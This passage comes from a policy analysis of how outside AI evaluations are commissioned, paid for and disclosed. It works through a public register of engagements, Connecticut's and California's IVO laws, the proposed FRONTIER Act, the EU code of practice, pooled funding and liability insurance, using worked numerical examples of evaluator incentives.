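The missing number is how many evaluations began. A public register could supply it if evaluators had to enter each engagement before they saw any results. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for planning AI evaluations, recommends submitting the plan to a time-stamped repository in advance. METR labels the evaluations on its website "Partnership" or "No company involvement". This is a useful start, but the list covers only work METR has published.

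| When | What the register would record |
|---|---|
| Before testing | Developer, evaluator, purpose, planned dates, payer, and who can redact or stop the report |
| When testing ends | Whether the evaluator finished, who ended the work if not, and the number of serious findings |
| On publication | Whether redactions affected the conclusions |
| Six months later | What the developer did about each finding, and whether anyone retested the model |

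The first entry would reveal little more than the least informative public notice that Charnock and colleagues consider, which names the developer and gives the purpose and dates of a review. They rightly say that such a notice provides very limited accountability by itself. It becomes useful when there is one for every engagement. In the example above, readers would see that 400 evaluations began and 300 reports were published, and could ask about the other 100. Researchers could also compare payers. If developers abandoned 20% of the evaluations that donors funded but only 5% of those they paid for themselves, that would suggest they were choosing evaluators whose findings they had less reason to fear.

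The last entry would address the problem of private fixes. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers publish which of an evaluator's recommendations they will adopt, and then report their progress. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a stricter procedure for private bodies that a government would license to certify AI. The company would document and justify its corrections, and the certifier would retest the system and check that the fix had not broken something related. The company and the body overseeing the certifier would receive the full record, and others would get anonymous totals. These would show how often developers fix problems, but customers would need developers' names to reward the careful ones.

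A register need not expose dangerous details. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to withhold information that could enable misuse, and an entry such as "one serious finding, fixed and retested" would reveal almost nothing to an attacker. An entry about an unreleased model could stay sealed until the model's release or the end of a fixed period, whichever came first. Without the fixed period, a developer could hide a bad evaluation indefinitely by using the model only internally.

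Developers could still avoid the rule by describing an evaluation as an informal pilot, so the rule would have to cover any outsider who uses non-public access to test a model or review safety practices. They could also choose more lenient evaluators, as sellers do in Farhi and colleagues' model when certifiers must publish rejections. The register would show that choice, but it would not record evaluations that developers never allowed to begin.

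## Laws and proposals that would change who hires and pays evaluators

A register would not stop developers from choosing lenient evaluators. Several American states and the European Union have adopted rules on outside evaluation, and Congress is considering more. Many of the American rules rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or approves to certify AI developers or systems. None of the American schemes described here has started operating, so their effects can only be predicted.

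### Certificates that help a company in court

Connecticut's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) sets up a pilot that runs from October 2027 to March 2031. The state's consumer protection department can approve up to five IVOs, and AI companies can choose whether to use them. Each IVO proposes which harms it will check for, how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it. IVOs could therefore set different standards, and the department would have to judge whether each was strict enough.

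If someone sues over an injury or property damage, the company can show the court its certificate, as long as the certificate covers that kind of harm. It can't use the certificate against the state's attorney general, or if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or ignored corrections that the IVO required. The act does not say who pays, so the company that wants the certificate will presumably choose the IVO and pay it.

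An earlier version of California's bill SB 813 would have given developers a much larger reward, a shield from liability, if they met the standards of an approved private body. Weil wrote in July 2026 that the bill had failed, but the legislature then passed a weaker version, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until the start of 2028 to set criteria for IVOs. No company has to hire one. An IVO may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result.

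In a lawsuit over harm from AI, California will treat the fact that an audit took place as "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A company therefore benefits from having an audit whether or not it passed, because its lawyers can mention the audit and the other side will have to ask what it found. Governor Newsom also signed a bill that CIO Dive describes as creating a state registry of AI auditors. Unlike a register of engagements, a list of auditors won't show which evaluations developers abandoned.

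### Why a legal benefit raises demand for passes

Suppose a certificate would save a developer $10 million in expected damages. A strict IVO requires $8 million of safety work before granting one, and a lenient IVO requires $1 million. Ignoring any accidents the work prevents, the developer gains $2 million from the strict IVO and $9 million from the lenient one. If courts treat every certificate alike, the legal benefit encourages developers to get certified but gives them no reason to choose a rigorous evaluation.

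The result changes if the victim's lawyers can show that an IVO is lenient. If its certificate then saves the developer only $2 million, the developer gains $1 million from the lenient IVO and does better with the strict one. A jury can discount Connecticut's certificate because it is only evidence, but it could not discount a certificate that gave the developer a full shield.

A shield also discourages safety measures that the certificate doesn't require. Suppose an extra safeguard costs $3 million and would prevent $10 million of expected damages. A developer that has to pay those damages will buy it, but one with a shield has no financial reason to. Weil makes this objection to the original SB 813. The objection is weaker for Connecticut's pilot, because a certified company can still lose in court there.

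### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require the largest developers to undergo outside assessment. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. A cosponsor wanted a committee vote in September and, after the Hugging Face attack, new rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). *US HB9925* (LegiScan, 2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. As of mid-September, none of the AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

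The strictest rules would cover developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would report at least every six months on whether the developer was controlling catastrophic risks, including those from models used only internally.

The IVO would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, which would rule out the silent exit that METR offered in its spring review. The developer could redact the public version to protect trade secrets or security, but would have to explain the redactions. The government could see the full report and ask for a review of redactions it thought were too broad. In a case like METR's November report, the public might still not see the most informative evidence, but someone outside the company could check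 it.

The developer would still choose its IVO, and presumably pay it. The bill also provides for a separate yearly audit of whether developers follow their own safety policies, and it forbids making the auditor's payment depend on the verdict. It leaves conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to later regulations.

The standard for a favorable verdict is also easy to interpret loosely. Under it, risk is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. If regulators read this as a comparison of averages, a model expected to bring $50 billion in benefits could pass with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, because the expected damage is only $10 billion. An evaluator who wanted to please a developer could raise the estimate of benefits without changing any safety results.

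If the bill passes, it will also bar states from imposing new audit duties on developers for catastrophic risks. That would probably displace Illinois's SB 315, which requires yearly outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Duball and White (2026), in *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line*, called that requirement the first of its kind. The voluntary schemes in Connecticut and California seem less likely to be displaced, since they don't require developers to do anything.

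### The European code of practice

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that could cause large-scale harm, signatories agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators as well as doing their own tests. They can skip the outside evaluation only if the model is as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

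The developer chooses the evaluator but has to explain the choice to the EU's AI Office, and its own report to the office has to include any available outside reports or justify having none. These requirements should discourage it from quietly choosing a weak evaluator. The second exception is harder to police, because a developer could offer terms so restrictive that good evaluators would refuse them. The public may get only a summary of the developer's report.

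The AI Act also lets the European Commission demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it on the Commission's behalf, and fine a developer that refuses access. Britain's and America's institutes have no such power. The Commission chooses the evaluator in these cases, so an evaluator would not win the work by having a reputation among developers for leniency.

| Rule | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | What the public sees | What the result is worth |
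|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut pilot | The company, presumably | Not specified | Participation must be "transparent"; details unsettled | A certificate is evidence in some private lawsuits |
| California SB 813 | The company | The company may pay | No duty to publish results | An audit is relevant in a lawsuit over harm |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | The developer, among licensed IVOs | The developer, presumably | A summary and a redacted report | Helps meet a legal duty; no liability shield |
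| EU code | The developer | The developer, in practice | A summary at most, in many cases | Helps show compliance with the AI Act |

### Whether a licence would keep competing IVOs strict

Supporters of IVOs answer the charge that developers will pick lenient ones by proposing government oversight of the IVOs. According to Weil, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposes "regulatory markets", in which governments license private regulators and hold them to public safety standards, and developers pay them. Dean Ball argues for a similar system and compares it to bank supervision. Both think private experts understand the technology better than legislators and can update their methods faster than governments can rewrite rules.

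Fathom, a nonprofit that has turned these ideas into model legislation, supports the FRONTIER Act for the same reasons. It points out that the bill sets one public standard, lets licensed IVOs compete on methods, and allows the government to revoke an IVO's licence if its work proves unsound. Competition would then reward better methods, and the fear of losing a licence would prevent leniency.

That depends on how often the government catches a false pass. Suppose six developers are large enough to need an IVO, and three IVOs have two clients each. By the earlier condition, pN > 1, honesty is more profitable for each IVO only if the chance of exposure is above 50%, compared with 17% for a single IVO with all six clients. If more IVOs are licensed, the government therefore has to check more.

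The FRONTIER Act lets officials order a new assessment to check an earlier one. Suppose accidents and leaks expose 10% of false passes, and a repeat assessment detects 80% of those it examines. The government would then have to repeat about 56% of assessments to keep the three IVOs honest, compared with about 9% if there were only one IVO. But a single IVO could become careless without rivals, as Barnett warned.

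The bill also discourages IVOs from being lenient. An IVO whose client turns out to have mishandled a catastrophic risk keeps its licence only if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. However, this rule may also encourage IVOs to protect themselves with long lists of warnings.

Checking outcomes works much less well for rare disasters. Suppose each developer had a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe each year under strict IVOs and a 2% chance under lenient ones. With six developers, the chance of no catastrophe in five years would be 86% under strict IVOs and 55% under lenient ones. A government that waited for a disaster before revoking licences would probably learn nothing in that time. Connecticut can also revoke an IVO's approval when a certified model causes harm that the IVO should have prevented, but this threat is more useful for common injuries than for catastrophes.

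Repeating some of the IVOs' assessments takes fewer experts than conducting all of them, so Weil goes too far in objecting that a government able to second-guess IVOs would hardly need them. But the government would still need some experts as good as those at the IVOs. It could not rely on lawsuits to check the IVOs instead, because under the FRONTIER Act nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe except for death or serious injury that the IVO caused through wilful misconduct.

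### Pooled levies and regulators that choose

A law could remove evaluators' reason to be lenient by preventing developers from choosing them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes that companies pay a compulsory fee into a common fund. An administrator independent of both the companies and the evaluators would then assign and pay an evaluator for each job. A similar combination of assigned auditors and central payment reduced false reports in Gujarat.

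IVOs would bid for a job by submitting a plan of what they would test and what access they needed. The administrator would reject technically inadequate bids before comparing prices, so a cheap but superficial evaluation could not win. A company could object to an evaluator that had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but it could not pick the replacement. Evaluators would earn their fees by completing agreed stages of the work and would earn no more for finding more faults. This would avoid the problem Bova and colleagues found with paying for each catch.

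The fee has to be compulsory. If one developer supplied 40% of a voluntary fund, its threat to leave would pressure every evaluator the fund paid. The paper cites Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta initially put $130 million into an irrevocable trust, but the board still depends on Meta to add money to it. By contrast, American law requires companies to fund the board that oversees their auditors.

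Part of the fund would go into a reserve for repeating evaluations and checking fixes, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block its use. The reserve would address the shortage of independent repetition in published AI results. The main new risk is that a developer could influence the administrator and so affect who evaluates every company, whereas influencing one evaluator in today's market affects only that evaluator's reports.

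A regulator can also hire the evaluator and bill the company. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can appoint an outside expert to review a financial firm at the firm's expense, though it sometimes lets the firm choose the expert. American drug companies pay fees that help fund the government's review of their products. When the government appoints or employs the reviewer, a company can't punish strictness by taking its business elsewhere. The company can still lobby the government, and a regulator that has already approved a model may not want an evaluator to prove it wrong.

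### Insurance and the largest losses

Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer could hire the same experts as an IVO, but it would lose money if they underestimated the risk. It could make safety fixes a condition of cover and raise the premium after a major change, such as a new training run. It could also charge more when a developer's models were hard to examine, which would give developers a reason to let evaluators in. Weil argues that Congress could amend the FRONTIER Act to add insurance.

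This addresses the weak demand for rigor when AI harms people who aren't the developer's customers, but only if the law makes the developer liable for that harm. Otherwise, the insurer has no reason to care about the harm, because its client wouldn't have to pay for it.

It also works only for losses the insurer can afford. Suppose the insurer can pay out at most $5 billion. If a developer has a 10% chance each year of causing $500 million in damage, the insurer expects to pay $50 million a year, and it loses an average of $25 million a year if it underestimates the risk by half. Suppose there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer can pay only $5 billion of any loss, so it expects to pay $5 million a year. If its evaluator wrongly put the chance at one in ten thousand, the evaluator would underestimate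 the expected damage by $900 million a year, but the insurer would undercharge by only $4.5 million.

Competition would not correct the mistake quickly. An insurer that was too optimistic about common accidents would soon lose money on claims, but an insurer that covered six such developers would expect a catastrophe about once in 167 years. Until one happened, the insurer with the most optimistic evaluator could offer the lowest premium and win the most business, so developers would in effect be shopping for a favorable evaluation again.

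For the largest losses, Weil suggests several additions. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones. Developers could share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them caused, as owners of American nuclear reactors do. If six developers could each pay $50 billion, together they would face $300 million of the $1 billion in expected yearly damage, and each would have a reason to want its rivals evaluated strictly. A government guarantee could compensate victims for damage above the developers' combined $300 billion, but it would not give developers any further reason to be careful.

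Weil also wants courts to award punitive damages for near misses. If the developer in the example has a 10% chance each year of nearly causing the catastrophe, damages of $10 billion for each near miss would make it face the full expected cost of $1 billion. But the developer would also have a strong reason to hide near misses, which would make evaluators with access to its internal records more important.

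### Terms for access and for missing evidence

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026 leaves developers free to choose and pay their evaluators, but proposes five conditions to limit the harm from that arrangement. They include secure funding and limits on commercial ties. The letter also calls for developers to bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree, which would make it harder for a developer to rely on one friendly evaluator. It also calls for evaluators to have the same access as senior staff doing similar work, private conversations with employees, and direct contact with the company's board.

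The letter also asks for protection from hostile lawsuits, which would make it less risky for evaluators to report honestly. It says evaluators should control what they write and disclose the terms of their access. Developers could redact only for a limited time and only to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. The intellectual property exception would probably have covered much of what Anthropic removed from METR's November report.

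The letter does not call for developers to announce when they abandon an evaluation. It cites METR's spring review as an early use of the forum's more detailed standard, although that review let companies withdraw without announcing it. Because its terms are voluntary, the letter also can't stop a developer from hiring an evaluator who accepts weaker terms. A law could do so by making such terms a condition of an IVO's licence.

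Rules about payment won't help if the evaluator can't see the evidence. *Key Institutional Considerations* therefore proposes that "insufficient evidence" should be a valid finding, so that a developer can't get a pass by withholding records. An evaluator who must choose between pass and fail may give the developer the benefit of the doubt, particularly if the developer is a client. The paper also proposes that an arbitrator settle disputes over access and that a public statement give the overall result and its limits.

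An evaluator could misuse the new finding to avoid issuing an awkward fail. The finding could also be unfair to a cooperative developer when no reliable test yet exists for the danger in question. The evaluator should therefore report whether the evidence is missing because the developer withheld it or because no good test exists. Withholding evidence delays a release if the law requires a pass, but if the law bans only the release of models that fail, a developer can withhold damaging evidence and release the model anyway.
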